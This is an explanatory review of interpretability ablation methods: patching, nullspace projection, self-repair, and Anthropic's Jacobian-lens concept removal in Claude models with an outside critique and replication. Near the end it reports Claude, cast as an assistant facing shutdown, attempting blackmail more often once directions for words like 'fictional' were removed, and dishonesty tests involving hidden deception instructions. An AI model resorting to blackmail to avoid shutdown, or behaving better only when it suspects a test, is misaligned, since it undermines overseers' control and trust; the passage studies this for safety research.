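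The algebra also allows another description, in which the MLP contains two subspaces that both carry the order of the names and normally cancel, like the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) in the opening example. Makelov and colleagues consider this less plausible because the cancellation would have to be nearly exact in many layers, and because they found the same effect with random weights.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain more generally why patching part of an activation can have a larger effect than patching all of it. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts add up to the effect of patching the whole. In GPT-2, patching the whole MLP activation had an effect of −8% and patching only the learned direction had an effect of 46.7%, so the remaining directions should contribute about −55%. The learned direction's larger effect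 doesn't mean that it isolates the feature better.

Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of the excess to how researchers train the direction. The usual objective rewards ever larger effects on the output, so training tends to find directions whose effects the rest of the activation would normally counteract. In the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained this way changed the answer to a sentiment task three times as much as replacing the entire input did. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the objective, training the direction to match the effect the network itself produces.

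### Which projections are at risk

Makelov and colleagues and Wu and colleagues tested patching, so their percentages don't measure how often a nullspace projection goes wrong. The algebra still applies, because projecting out u is the same as patching from an activation whose component along u is zero. However, researchers choose the direction differently for the two methods.

Distributed alignment search selects directions that change the output, so it may select a dormant one. A probe is trained to predict the property. A coordinate that never varies doesn't improve the prediction, so a probe trained with a penalty on large weights gives it no weight. Mean projection and LEACE are safer still, because they move activations only along differences between the class means and therefore don't change a coordinate that is the same on every input.

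But a probe may rely heavily on a coordinate that varies only a little, if this helps it to cancel noise. Suppose the property z is +1 or −1, e is independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the activation is (z + e, 0.1e). The second coordinate contains no information about z. Subtracting ten times the second coordinate from the first, however, gives exactly z, so the best probe has the direction (1, −10). Projecting this out gives approximately

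(0.99z + e, 0.1e + 0.099z)

The second coordinate now depends on z, so any later layer that reads it will respond to the property for the first time. A check for unusual values might miss this, because the shift of 0.099 is only about one standard deviation. Mean projection would remove (1, 0), the direction between the class means, and leave the second coordinate unchanged.

The checks for patching also work for projection with little change. In an MLP's hidden layer, an experimenter can split the direction into its ignored and read parts, project out only the read part, and see whether the effect remains. The experimenter can also measure how much ordinary activations vary along the read part. If they hardly vary, the projection's effect probably comes from somewhere else. A third check is to ablate the whole component. If projecting out one direction does much more harm than removing the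 MLP's entire output, the projection may have disturbed a balance between directions, as in the two-coordinate example.

Deleting the whole residual stream would destroy the computation, so it would not be a useful comparison. Makelov and colleagues still recommend searching for directions in the stream, because every update at a token position passes through it and earlier layers therefore cannot bypass the intervention. They also advise against relying on the model's output alone. When they checked which parts of GPT-2 write to the stream direction, they found that only the attention heads already known to produce the signal wrote different values for the two name orders. The direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the later heads' attention is most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

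### When an unusual activation matters

Interchange interventions can produce activations that no input produces, although Wu and colleagues suggest otherwise. In the copying network, natural activations have the form (t, 0, t), but copying only the third value from another input's activations gives (x, 0, x'), which no input produces unless x = x'. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* gives the example of a disc, where a combination of two points in the disc can lie outside it.

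The arrangement of the activations determines how unusual they are after projection. If they fill a disc, projecting them onto a line through its centre keeps them inside the disc. But if they lie on a ring, as they might for days of the week, the same projection moves most of them into the empty middle.

Grant, Han and colleagues measured the divergence of three methods: adding the difference between two class means, reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder (a network that rebuilds an activation from a few active features), and a version of distributed alignment search. They did not include projection.

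They then asked when such divergence matters. If ψ is the computation that follows and X is a set of activations, they define the behavioural null-space as

N(ψ, X) = {v : ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X}

The nullspace of a single matrix W is the set of vectors that W sends to zero. For all the later layers together, ψ, the corresponding set contains the displacements that never change the output. Such a displacement doesn't affect a claim about what ψ computes overall, but it may still affect a claim about a step inside ψ, because two intermediate values could both change and later cancel out.

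The definition is stricter than an experiment usually requires. For a particular ablation, it is enough that each altered activation gives the same output as its original. If later layers use only the sign of some component, changing that component from 1 to 4 has no effect on the output, even if the value 4 never occurs with the rest of the activation. Grant and colleagues give a case like this as an example of harmless divergence. But adding 3 to a component of −1 would change its sign, so this displacement of 3 isn't in the null-space of the full set.

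Divergence is pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is silent on the relevant natural inputs, and this undermines the claim the experiment is meant to support. In one of their examples, class A has the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The next layer has three units:

- unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
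- unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers "A" if the sum of the units is positive. On natural inputs, only the first two units are active. To turn B into A, one might add the difference between the class means, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B activation becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network answers "A", but only because unit 3 has a value of 0.5. The intervention appears to confirm a hypothesis about how the network recognises class A, but it relies on a unit that the network never uses to recognise that class.

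Projecting out the same mean difference doesn't activate unit 3 for any of the four activations, but it changes the second B activation to about (0.33, 0.33, 1, 0.67), which makes unit 1 positive and the answer "A". The network normally uses unit 1, so checking for newly active units would not reveal this error.

A hidden pathway can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class, C, whose score is unit 3 plus a context value minus 1. On the natural activations, C wins only if the context value exceeds 1.25, but the intervention lowers this threshold to 0.75. An experimenter who tests only low context values would see the expected answer "A" and might miss the problem. The researchers therefore recommend reporting how far an intervention moves activations outside the null-space and testing it in varied contexts.

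Whether an off-distribution activation invalidates an ablation depends on whether later computation responds to the unusual part, and on what the experimenter claims. The projection in the two-coordinate example is good evidence that the direction can affect the output, but no evidence that the network normally uses the feature. A projection that produces only in-distribution values can also mislead, as the noise-cancelling probe shows.

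Grant and colleagues also tried to reduce divergence during training. For each intervention, they average natural activations that have the intended combination of properties, and add a penalty when the altered activation ĥ is far from this average h\*:

penalty = ½|ĥ − h\*|² − ½cos(ĥ, h\*)

In a 7-billion-parameter language model, adding this penalty with a small weight to the usual objective of distributed alignment search moved the altered activations closer to natural ones and kept the interventions as accurate as before.

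They then tested a modified penalty, applied only to the subspaces thought to matter, on artificial data with ten classes. Used alone, it kept the altered activations closer to natural ones than the usual objective did. The earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance the points of one set must move to turn it into the other, was 0.007 instead of 0.032, and accuracy was 99.9% instead of 99.7%. The modified penalty also transferred better to classes not used in training. Across these runs, divergence during training explained 73% of the variance in accuracy on the new classes. This is encouraging evidence that staying close to natural activations is useful, but the setting was very simple, and the researchers caution that a smaller divergence doesn't rule out hidden pathways.

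The method would be hard to apply to projection because it needs natural examples of the intended result, and there may be none for a subject without grammatical number.

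## Later layers that make up for an ablation

A dormant pathway can make a feature look important when the network doesn't normally use it. An ablation can also make a feature look unimportant even though the network uses it on every input. Later layers may respond to the change and restore part of what the ablation removed, leaving the output almost the same. Researchers call this self-repair.

### Direct and total effects

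Suppose the score of the right answer is the sum of three parts. Component A adds 2, a later layer B adds −1, and everything else adds 3, so the score is 4. B's contribution depends on A's output and is 0 when A adds nothing. Deleting A while holding B at −1 lowers the score to 2. This change of −2 is the direct effect, the loss of A's own contribution to the output. If B can change, the score falls only to 3. This change of −1 is the total effect, and the difference of 1 is the compensation.

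Ordinary ablations, including nullspace projection, measure the total effect, because every later layer runs on the altered activation. The total effect can also be much larger than the direct effect, especially for early layers, whose output is mainly used by later layers.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared the effect of ablating a layer with the layer's direct effect in a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla language model. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated a layer by replacing its output at the last token with its output on other prompts, using 15 in each case. They estimated the direct effect, which is the layer's own contribution to the score of the most likely word, by multiplying the layer's output by the model's output matrix with the normalisation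 factor held fixed.

For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer lowered the most likely word's score by less than the layer's direct effect. McGrath and colleagues had expected it to lower the score by at least that much, since ablation removes the layer's contribution and may also disrupt later layers. When they ablated attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the most likely word than before, while the other attention layers' contributions hardly changed. They named the effect after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off. Late MLPs, which lowered the most likely word's score in the intact model, compensated by lowering it less after the ablation.

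The researchers measured compensation by adding up the changes in the direct effects of all later layers. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost score. At layer 23 of 32, a straight line relating direct effect to compensation explained 92% of the variance across prompts. The 92% measures how predictable the compensation was, and the share of the lost score restored was smaller.

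Wang and colleagues had earlier found backup attention heads in GPT-2 and suggested that dropout during training had produced them. Chinchilla showed self-repair even though it was trained without dropout, but dropout may still have contributed to self-repair in GPT-2.

### Single attention heads on ordinary text

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated one attention head at a time on ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct word's score minus the change in the head's direct effect on that score. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

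In several families of models, later layers partly made up for the loss of many heads. The loss was partly offset even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where no attention layer or MLP follows and only the final normalisation can compensate. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so normalisation enlarges what remains. If the right word has a score of 15, enlarging it by 2% adds 0.3, which offsets more than half of a 0.5 drop. For one head in Pythia-160M, the enlargement occurred on 91% of the tokens studied with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

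Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they consider this only a rough indication. They capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100 before averaging, so negative values counted as zero and noise alone can produce a positive average. Elsewhere they give 30% as a share of the self-repair, which would be a smaller amount whenever the repair is incomplete.

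Another part of the repair came from small sets of MLP neurons that lower the right word's score in the intact model and lower it less after the ablation. In one experiment on Llama-7B, the most helpful of the last MLP's 11,008 neurons made up for 10% of a head's direct effect on over 40% of the tokens studied. Rushing and Nanda chose the most helpful neuron separately for each token, which favours large values. Different neurons also helped on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens.

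The amount of repair varied greatly from token to token, even for a single head. Some tokens showed almost no repair, while on others the right word's score rose after the ablation. For some heads, the direct effect hardly predicted the change in the score. An average effect near zero can therefore result from large effects in opposite directions. Rushing and Nanda thought it unlikely that a single mechanism could explain results this noisy.

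### Normal computation or a reaction to damage

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose a single mechanism in which some later components always oppose the signal, and deleting the signal merely ends their opposition. B in the opening example could work like this, always subtracting half of A's contribution. Deleting A can't distinguish this from a B that stays at −1 until A's signal is almost gone and then drops to 0, but halving A's contribution can. A proportional B would then contribute −0.5, giving a score of 3.5, while a switching B would still contribute −1, giving a score of 3.

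The researchers used this idea in four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the margin between the right and wrong answers. They gave each core neuron values between those it takes on a true statement and on a matching false one. On their scale, a dose λ of 1 is the neuron's normal value, −1 is its value on the other statement, and 0 is halfway between. At each dose, they measured how much other directions contributed to the answer. A direction here is the fixed vector that one neuron or a similarly small unit writes to the residual stream. They fitted

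contribution = constant + γλ

Of the 81 directions that the core can influence, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. Ahmad and colleagues call 52 of these counterweights because their slope was negative, meaning their opposition weakens as the core signal weakens. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each direction's range.

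A nonzero slope shows that a direction responds to the core, but not that the response is linear. The results at intermediate doses are better evidence of linearity, although other smooth curves might fit them too. The researchers studied only one task. They also selected directions whose weights promote or suppress words about truth, so the proportion of counterweights may be different elsewhere in the network.

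Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses checked. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's much higher estimate, because deleting a whole head tends to shorten the residual stream, while moving a neuron to another natural value doesn't necessarily do so.

On this scale, setting a neuron to zero can be an extreme dose. Suppose a core neuron is 6 on a true statement and 4 on the matching false one, so the midpoint is 5. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement gives a dose of −5, because zero is five times as far below the midpoint as 4 is. Counterweights may then respond to an exaggerated signal of falsehood rather than to a missing signal.

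Later layers also oppose earlier ones in unaltered networks. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) reports this in five of seven families of open models. Each layer's contribution tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The pattern was absent early in training and developed later. Doubling a layer's contribution to the next layer's input made the next layer oppose it more strongly. Removing the contribution made the next layer's contribution point partly in the removed direction, especially early in the network.

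This makes it more plausible that ordinary computation produces some self-repair, but it can't be the only source, because GPT-2 has backup heads and doesn't show this pattern between neighbouring layers. Patrawala and colleagues also caution that removing a layer's whole contribution creates states that don't occur in normal use, and that the compensation they saw may have another cause.

Some backups may contribute nothing until the main component is gone. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proves that measuring components one at a time in the intact network can fail to distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant component. But a backup that is dormant in one task may be active in others. Rushing and Nanda report that GPT-2's backup heads for copying names also copy names on ordinary text. They also copied names when they received the residual stream that the main heads normally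 read. This suggests that the main heads normally signal that the task is done, and the backup heads act when this signal is missing.

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* reports that compensation in image classifiers depends on what the removed block had computed, whereas a general reaction to disturbance should depend mainly on the size of the disturbance. Together with the counterweights, this favours the view that much self-repair is normal computation responding to a changed input. The part due to normalisation, however, follows from the change in the stream's length, regardless of what the removed component computed.

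### How patching and ablation can disagree without any repair

An ablation can also look harmless when later layers don't respond at all. In *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, Khemais studies an idealised network whose output is

F(x) = F₀(x) + α₁(x)v₁ + … + α_k(x)v_k

Each v is a fixed direction, and each α is the amount that one component adds along it for input x. The sign of a linear score of F determines which of two answers the network gives. By assumption, deleting one term leaves the others unchanged, which rules out self-repair.

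Suppose a network's score is the sum of two components' contributions, each 1 on a source input and −0.5 on a base input, so the scores are 2 and −1. Copying either component's value from the source to the base raises the base's score by 1.5, to 0.5, which reverses the answer. Deleting it raises the score by only 0.5, to −0.5, so the answer stays the same. Patching suggests that each component controls the decision, while ablation suggests that the network can do without it. The results differ because the effect of patching depends on how much a component's contribution differs between the two inputs, and the effect of ablation depends only on its contribution to the base input.

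Khemais uses the term "conditional collapse" for an ablation that makes a network treat two kinds of input alike. Suppose a network must apply rule A to one kind of input and rule B to another, and chooses A when a score is positive. If the scores are 3 and −1, and the deleted terms contribute 2 and −2, both scores become 1. The network then applies rule A to both kinds and always gets the second wrong. The theory requires the deleted contributions to be equal and opposite, and nothing else to distinguish the inputs. An experimenter who tested only inputs of the first kind would see no damage.

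The tests of the theory used only small transformers trained on artificial tasks. In the main task, the network received a list of keys and values and had to recall the value for a given key. A marker showed whether the query contained the key itself or a fixed substitute. In one network, patching the first layer's MLP reversed the answer for 85% of the pairs, yet ablating it through the weights still left 57% of the answers correct. This fits the predicted disagreement between patching and ablation, though a trained network may also compensate for an ablation.

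The assumption that the other terms stay the same often failed, since an MLP reads the output of the attention heads in its own layer. In one network, ablating a head made the network treat real keys as substitutes on 93% of the test inputs. When Khemais also ablated that layer's MLP, the network instead treated substitutes as real keys on 97.7%. Across 39 combinations of ablated components, the theory's predictions were less accurate when the components interacted more strongly (rank correlation −0.83). A threshold that separated accurate from inaccurate predictions in the first 14 combinations did not do so across all 39.

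### Projecting once or at every layer

After a projection at one layer, later layers can write along the removed direction again. Patrawala and colleagues' analysis suggests that this could happen as early as the next layer. They used a matrix to approximate a layer's response to small changes in its input, then computed the eigenvalues of the matrix's symmetric part. Where neighbouring layers opposed each other, many of the earlier layer's strongest directions had eigenvalues near −1, and others had eigenvalues near 0.5. If a projection lowers the component along a direction from 2 to 0 and the eigenvalue is −1, the next layer adds 2, restoring the component completely. If the eigenvalue is 0.5, the next layer subtracts another 1. However, a projection may change the activation too much for this approximation to hold.

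Projecting again after each later layer removes whatever that layer writes back along the ablated direction u. Suppose the score is 3 plus the component along u, and A writes 2 along u. If A's contribution is missing, a backup writes 1.5 along u. A single projection then lowers the score from 5 to 4.5, while repeated projection lowers it to 3. The difference of 1.5 is the amount that later computation restored along u after the single projection.

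Repeated projection doesn't stop every form of compensation. A backup may raise the right word's score by writing along another direction, and normalisation can still enlarge the rest of the stream. Repeating the projection also makes no difference when a counterweight stops subtracting once its input is gone. If A and B in the opening example both write along u, one projection after A lowers the score from 4 to 3, and further projections leave it at 3.

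Each further projection removes only what the layers in between have written along u. But this can include parts of unrelated features, so every repetition may disturb the network in a new way. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes an experiment that projected one direction out of all 80 layers of a language model. This changed every completion and removed most of the behaviour under study. Projecting out a random direction preserved the behaviour but changed 42 of 50 completions in one run and 44 of 50 in another. One different word can alter all the text after it, so these counts may exaggerate the disturbance. They also don't show how much of it came from repeating the projection, because the experiment had no random control at a single layer.

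Building the projection into one component's weights doesn't prevent later layers from compensating either. Khemais proves that editing a component's output matrix has exactly the same effect on later layers as projecting its output while the network runs. In the tests, the two methods' scores differed by less than 0.00001. Editing every writing matrix does prevent later layers from rewriting the direction, but it has the same side effects as projecting at every layer.

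An experimenter could eliminate compensation by holding all later layers at their values from the intact run. This isolates the direct effect, but the later layers produced those values while the information was still present, so the result can't show whether they needed it. Rushing and Nanda suggest holding only the normalisation factors fixed.

One can also project out the direction and then ablate later components, an approach similar to *Conditional Co-Ablation*. If ablating a component has a much larger effect after the projection than before it, that component may be a backup. Repeating the test with a random direction in place of u would show how much of the increase comes from disturbing the network twice.

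## Removing verbalizable concepts from Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic also project out directions at many consecutive layers, but they pick new directions for every token. They studied concepts that a model uses to reach an answer but doesn't write down. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the spider, but the word "spider" isn't in the prompt or the answer, "8". The researchers could read "spider" from the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at intermediate layers. They then removed concepts of this kind and tested what the model could no longer do.

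### A direction for every token

The researchers' method, the Jacobian lens, starts with a matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change to the activation at one layer changes the residual stream at the end of the network. They averaged this matrix over a thousand passages of text, including effects at the same token position and at all later ones, then multiplied it by the model's output matrix, which converts the final stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Each row of the product is a direction for one token, and moving the activation along it raises, on average, that token's score at the same position or later in the text. These directions outnumber the stream's dimensions and typically span it, so projecting all of them out would turn every activation into the zero vector.

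Only a few of these directions are strongly active at once. Gurnee and colleagues estimate that a typical position has around 25 active tokens between about 38% and 92% of the way through the model, where the lens gives its most meaningful readings. These tokens explain at most 10% more of the activations' variance than the same number of random directions. J-space is the researchers' name for the set of activations that a small number of token directions can produce with positive weights. It isn't a subspace, so no single projection has it as its nullspace.

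### Ten directions at a time

At each position, across a band of layers, the researchers found the ten most active token directions and set the activation's projection onto each of them to zero. When the directions overlap, only removing them jointly does this exactly, but the main text doesn't specify how the computation handles overlap. The light, medium and heavy versions of the ablation cover different ranges of layers. The researchers left in place the directions for the intact model's ten most likely output tokens, so that the ablation would disrupt the model's reasoning and not just stop it from saying the answer.

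This exemption only partly protects likely outputs, because projecting out "bigger" would also remove part of an overlapping direction, such as the one for "big". The ablation may also remove the directions of words the model will need later, before those words become likely outputs. For example, when Claude completed a rhyming couplet, the lens showed the rhyme "fight" at the start of the line, several words before Claude wrote it.

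A projection that varies with the input can also mislead later layers. Suppose an activation has one coordinate for each of two words, and the ablation sets the larger one to zero. Then (3, 2) becomes (0, 2), and (2, 3) becomes (2, 0). A new linear probe could still tell the two cases apart, because the zero marks the word that was stronger. But a later layer that compares the coordinates with fixed weights would treat the weaker word as the stronger one. In Claude, removing the ten most active words could similarly leave the eleventh as the strongest. Some errors may therefore come from misleading information, which Li and Janson call spoofing, rather than from missing information.

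### Which tasks depend on the removed directions

Two-hop questions, like the one about the spider, require the model to infer one fact before it can find another. Claude answered nearly all of them correctly without ablation, but the heavy ablation lowered its accuracy to almost zero.

The ablation disturbed most next-word predictions on ordinary documents much less than it disturbed answers to the two-hop questions. Where a prediction did change, the model usually stayed fluent but gave a more generic continuation. For example, in one passage the original prediction depended on the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because grammar and the neighbouring words determine much of ordinary text, and a model could predict those words even after considerable damage.

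The researchers also tested fourteen tasks. Even the heavy ablation had almost no effect on five of them: multiple-choice questions from the knowledge test MMLU, finding the odd one out, extracting an answer from a passage, classifying sentiment, and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. It made Sonnet 4.5 perform well below the intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller Claude model, on seven others: two-hop reasoning, trivia, analogies, summaries, translation, sonnets, and decoding a cipher that shifts every letter. The last two tasks used the same school maths problems. The ablation harmed Claude's performance much less when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly, presumably because the written steps replaced intermediate results it would otherwise have to hold in its activations.

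Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model can parse and classify text without the J-space but needs it to form abstract ideas about the context and use them flexibly. However, the tasks it could still do mostly involve choosing an option or copying a phrase, while many of those it failed require longer text. General damage to the model could produce the same pattern. If an ablation made 2% of tokens wrong at random, 98% of one-token answers would contain no errors, compared with only 36% of fifty-token answers.

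Two results count against this explanation. Nearly all the answers to two-hop questions were wrong even though they are short, and worked solutions to maths problems held up better than direct answers despite being longer. The trivia result is harder to reconcile with the researchers' account, because many trivia questions require only one fact, and the researchers elsewhere list one-step factual recall among the tasks that don't need the J-space.

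### Incoherent output and controls for size

In an experiment on how models write about thoughts and feelings, the researchers removed ten directions per position in layers 38% to 54% of the way through the model. Removing more directions, or removing them in later layers, tended to make the responses incoherent. Haiku 4.5 became incoherent before its writing changed in any other way. If the heavy ablation in the task battery extends beyond those layers, part of its effect on sonnets and summaries may be a general loss of coherence.

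Random directions are a poor control for this ablation because the ablation selects directions along which the activation is large. This selection would matter even if the token directions were meaningless. Suppose each of the 100,000 tokens in a vocabulary had a random direction. The ten directions best aligned with a given activation would each account for, on average, about 16 times as much of its squared length as one chosen at random. Removing those ten would move the activation about four times as far as removing ten chosen at random.

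For the two-hop questions and ordinary text, Gurnee and colleagues compare the medium ablation with removing random directions over the same layers. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the token directions unless the two changes were equally large. The study does report controls of matched size for the writing experiment, in which a language model graded how far each response used the language of sensation and feeling. The ablation greatly reduced this score in Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, while disturbances of matched size left it near its original level. In stories, the ablation again reduced such language but lowered graded quality only slightly. This is good evidence that the milder ablation has a specific effect on style, but it doesn't settle whether the heavier one has a specific effect on reasoning.

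Later layers can respond more strongly to one change than to another of the same length. The researchers fed single directions into the next MLP and compared the lengths of its outputs. In the middle layers, token directions produced outputs up to roughly ten times as long as random directions did. Removing token directions could therefore disrupt the network more than an equally large random change, regardless of what those tokens meant. A better control would remove the directions of other tokens.

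One of the study's smaller experiments compared removing a concept's direction with making an equally large change along another concept's direction. The researchers wrote sentences that implied a concept, such as one about croissants and the Louvre for France, and asked Claude to name either that country or a different one. They kept 63 items on which the unmodified model reliably did both, then removed only the direction for the implied concept. In later layers (75% to 92% of the way through), this made Claude less likely to say "France" in response to either question. In earlier layers (38% to 54%), Claude could still name France when asked to, but it also named France about five times as often when asked for a different country. The control change, along another country's direction, had a significantly smaller effect. The early direction apparently helps the model avoid the word, since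 general damage would not easily explain why Claude could still name the country but became worse at avoiding it.

### Swapping one concept for another

The study's swap experiments change a concept instead of deleting it. Let V have two columns, the directions for the original token and its replacement. The researchers compute the activation's coordinates c = V⁺h along these directions, exchange the two coordinates, and leave everything perpendicular to both directions unchanged:

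h' = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where σ exchanges the entries of c. If c is (4, 0.5), the swap produces (0.5, 4), whereas projecting out both directions would produce (0, 0).

When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "France" for "China", Claude answered three prompts about France with China's capital, language and continent. They then tested sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words. The swap made the predicted answer the most likely one in 76 of 192 trials, or 40%. Doubling the swap's strength raised this to 101 trials, or 53%. In the example above, the doubled swap changes the coordinates to (−3, 7.5), which overshoots both original values, so the higher success rate may come with a less natural activation.

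At normal strength, 42 of 48 swaps between countries worked, but none of the 48 between number words did. The swaps mostly failed when the original word had been only weakly active. Claude may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them along different directions from the number words. Likewise, if the model can still do a task after the ablation removes ten token directions, it may still be using the concepts in a form that these directions don't capture.

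General damage to the model would be unlikely to produce answers as specific as "Beijing" and "Asia", just as it would be unlikely to produce the predicted verb errors in BERT. Swaps can also show which tasks don't use a direction. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while Claude processed questions about a Spanish passage, it said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But when they made the same swap and asked Claude to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. This pattern held across eight passages.

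Swapping concepts also worked in Haiku 4.5, even though ablating ten directions had made its writing incoherent. On fifty two-hop questions, replacing the unspoken concept with another produced the answer matching the new concept 54% of the time in Haiku, compared with 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A swap disturbs a model less than the ablation because it changes two coordinates instead of deleting ten. Haiku's incoherence after the ablation is therefore not evidence that it lacks these representations.

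Another swap experiment indicates how much of a concept remains after the ablation. For each of 90 two-hop prompts, the researchers estimated a direction for the unspoken concept without using the lens, by averaging activations over other prompts that implied it. A combination of 25 token directions typically explained only 10% to 15% of the variance of this estimate. Swapping along that part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of the trials, and swapping along the remainder did so in 28%. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers held the concept's token coordinates at their original values, so later layers had evidently used the remainder to restore the concept in the token directions.

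This is why repeating the ablation across a band of layers helps. As in Jiang's networks, a new probe could probably still detect the concept afterwards, so the fall in two-hop accuracy is evidence only that Claude's later layers depend on the concept in one particular form.

### Nanda's objections

Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the study and published their responses in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One reviewer, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, also co-authored the work on dormant pathways. He is convinced that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the lens gives useful access to it. He found the swaps in two-hop reasoning more persuasive than most of the other evidence. But he considers the token directions noisy approximations,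 and he expects the noise to matter more when researchers intervene on activations than when they only read them.

A small calculation illustrates his argument. Suppose the model represents a concept along u, but the lens finds v = 0.8u + 0.6n, where n is perpendicular to u and has nothing to do with the concept. Projecting v out of an activation u gives

u − 0.8v = 0.36u − 0.48n

More than a third of the concept remains, and the ablation has also added −0.48 along n. Subtracting more of v, a technique called negative steering, can remove the rest. Subtracting 1.25v in total brings the component along u to zero but leaves −0.75n, a larger side effect. Nanda's review describes this trade-off in general terms. Some concepts also have no single-token name, so the lens gives only fragments or related words for them.

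Nanda is more doubtful about ablations in which the model then writes a long response. In one test, Claude played an AI assistant that learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The researchers removed the directions for 28 tokens, such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", at every position in the middle layers. Claude then remarked that the situation was a test in 3% of responses, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, up from 0. Nanda argues that the ablation may simply have kept Claude from writing words like "fictional", and that a model may behave differently if it never writes that it is being tested, because it reads its own earlier reasoning.

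He still expects some real effect, because the intact model never attempted blackmail, even in the roughly 52 responses that didn't mention a test. If each of those responses had had the 7% chance of blackmail seen after the ablation, the chance of seeing none would have been only about 2%, assuming the responses were independent. The missing remarks about a test therefore probably don't explain the whole change, though this doesn't rule out a general disturbance from the ablation.

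In a second ablation of a fixed list of tokens, Gurnee and colleagues compared a retrained Haiku 4.5 with the original. They had trained the model to write reflections on ethical principles when someone interrupted its work and asked for them, which also made it more honest in tests that never asked for a reflection. They then removed from both models the directions for words about ethics and reflection that had become more active after the training. The table gives average dishonesty scores, from 0 (honest) to 1 (dishonest), before and after the removal.

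| Test | Tokens removed | Original Haiku 4.5 | Retrained Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting on work that contains a fabricated software bug | 176 | 0.25 → 0.25 | 0.07 → 0.22 |
| Playing a role with hidden instructions to deceive | 63 | 0.38 → 0.48 | 0.05 → 0.23 |

In the first test, the ablation undid most of the improvement without affecting the original model, which supports the claim that the new behaviour depended on those words. In the second, the ablation increased dishonesty by 0.18 in the retrained model but also by 0.10 in the original, so more than half of the retrained model's increase may have little to do with the training. Even the first comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers chose words that training had made more active, so removing their directions probably changed the retrained model's activations more than the original's.

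### Replication on an open model

Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller model with public weights. They computed the lens from only 25 passages, because the original study had shown that a small sample works almost as well as a thousand. They don't report repeating the ten-direction ablation, so their results are evidence about the directions and the swaps, but not directly about the loss of reasoning in Sonnet 4.5.

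Swapping a word represented in the model's activations changed the model's reports in the expected direction, but only weakly. The tests on multilingual prompts and misspelled words replicated well, but those on poetry and arithmetic did not. Nanda suggests that the failures may come from errors in the replication or from Qwen's weaker abilities.

The most important discrepancy was on the two-hop questions. In Claude, swapping the unspoken concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the network's depth, which suggests that Claude works out the concept first and uses it to find the answer. In Qwen, swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that pairs such as "France" and "Paris" have closely related directions. Swapping "France" might then work partly because it also changes "Paris". If so, projecting out the direction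 for an intermediate concept could also remove part of the answer, even if the ablation doesn't target the answer's own direction.

The replication also compared ablation with negative steering. Qwen's vocabulary includes single Chinese tokens for phrases such as "what does it mean", and four of these appeared in the lens's output on ambiguous sentences, including puns and lines of poetry. The researchers subtracted the tokens' directions as strongly as they could without making the output incoherent. Qwen then missed the point more often, for instance answering a pun about boiled eggs with nutritional advice. Projecting out the same directions instead had little effect.

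If the direction is noisy, removing it leaves part of the concept in place, which would explain this difference. Alternatively, the model may not need these tokens, and strong negative steering may push the activation to values that disrupt how the model interprets a sentence. Steering with the four tokens reduced recognition more than the comparison runs did, so a purely general disturbance is less likely. But Nanda considers the results preliminary and notes that it is always hard to rule out that steering is simply breaking the model.
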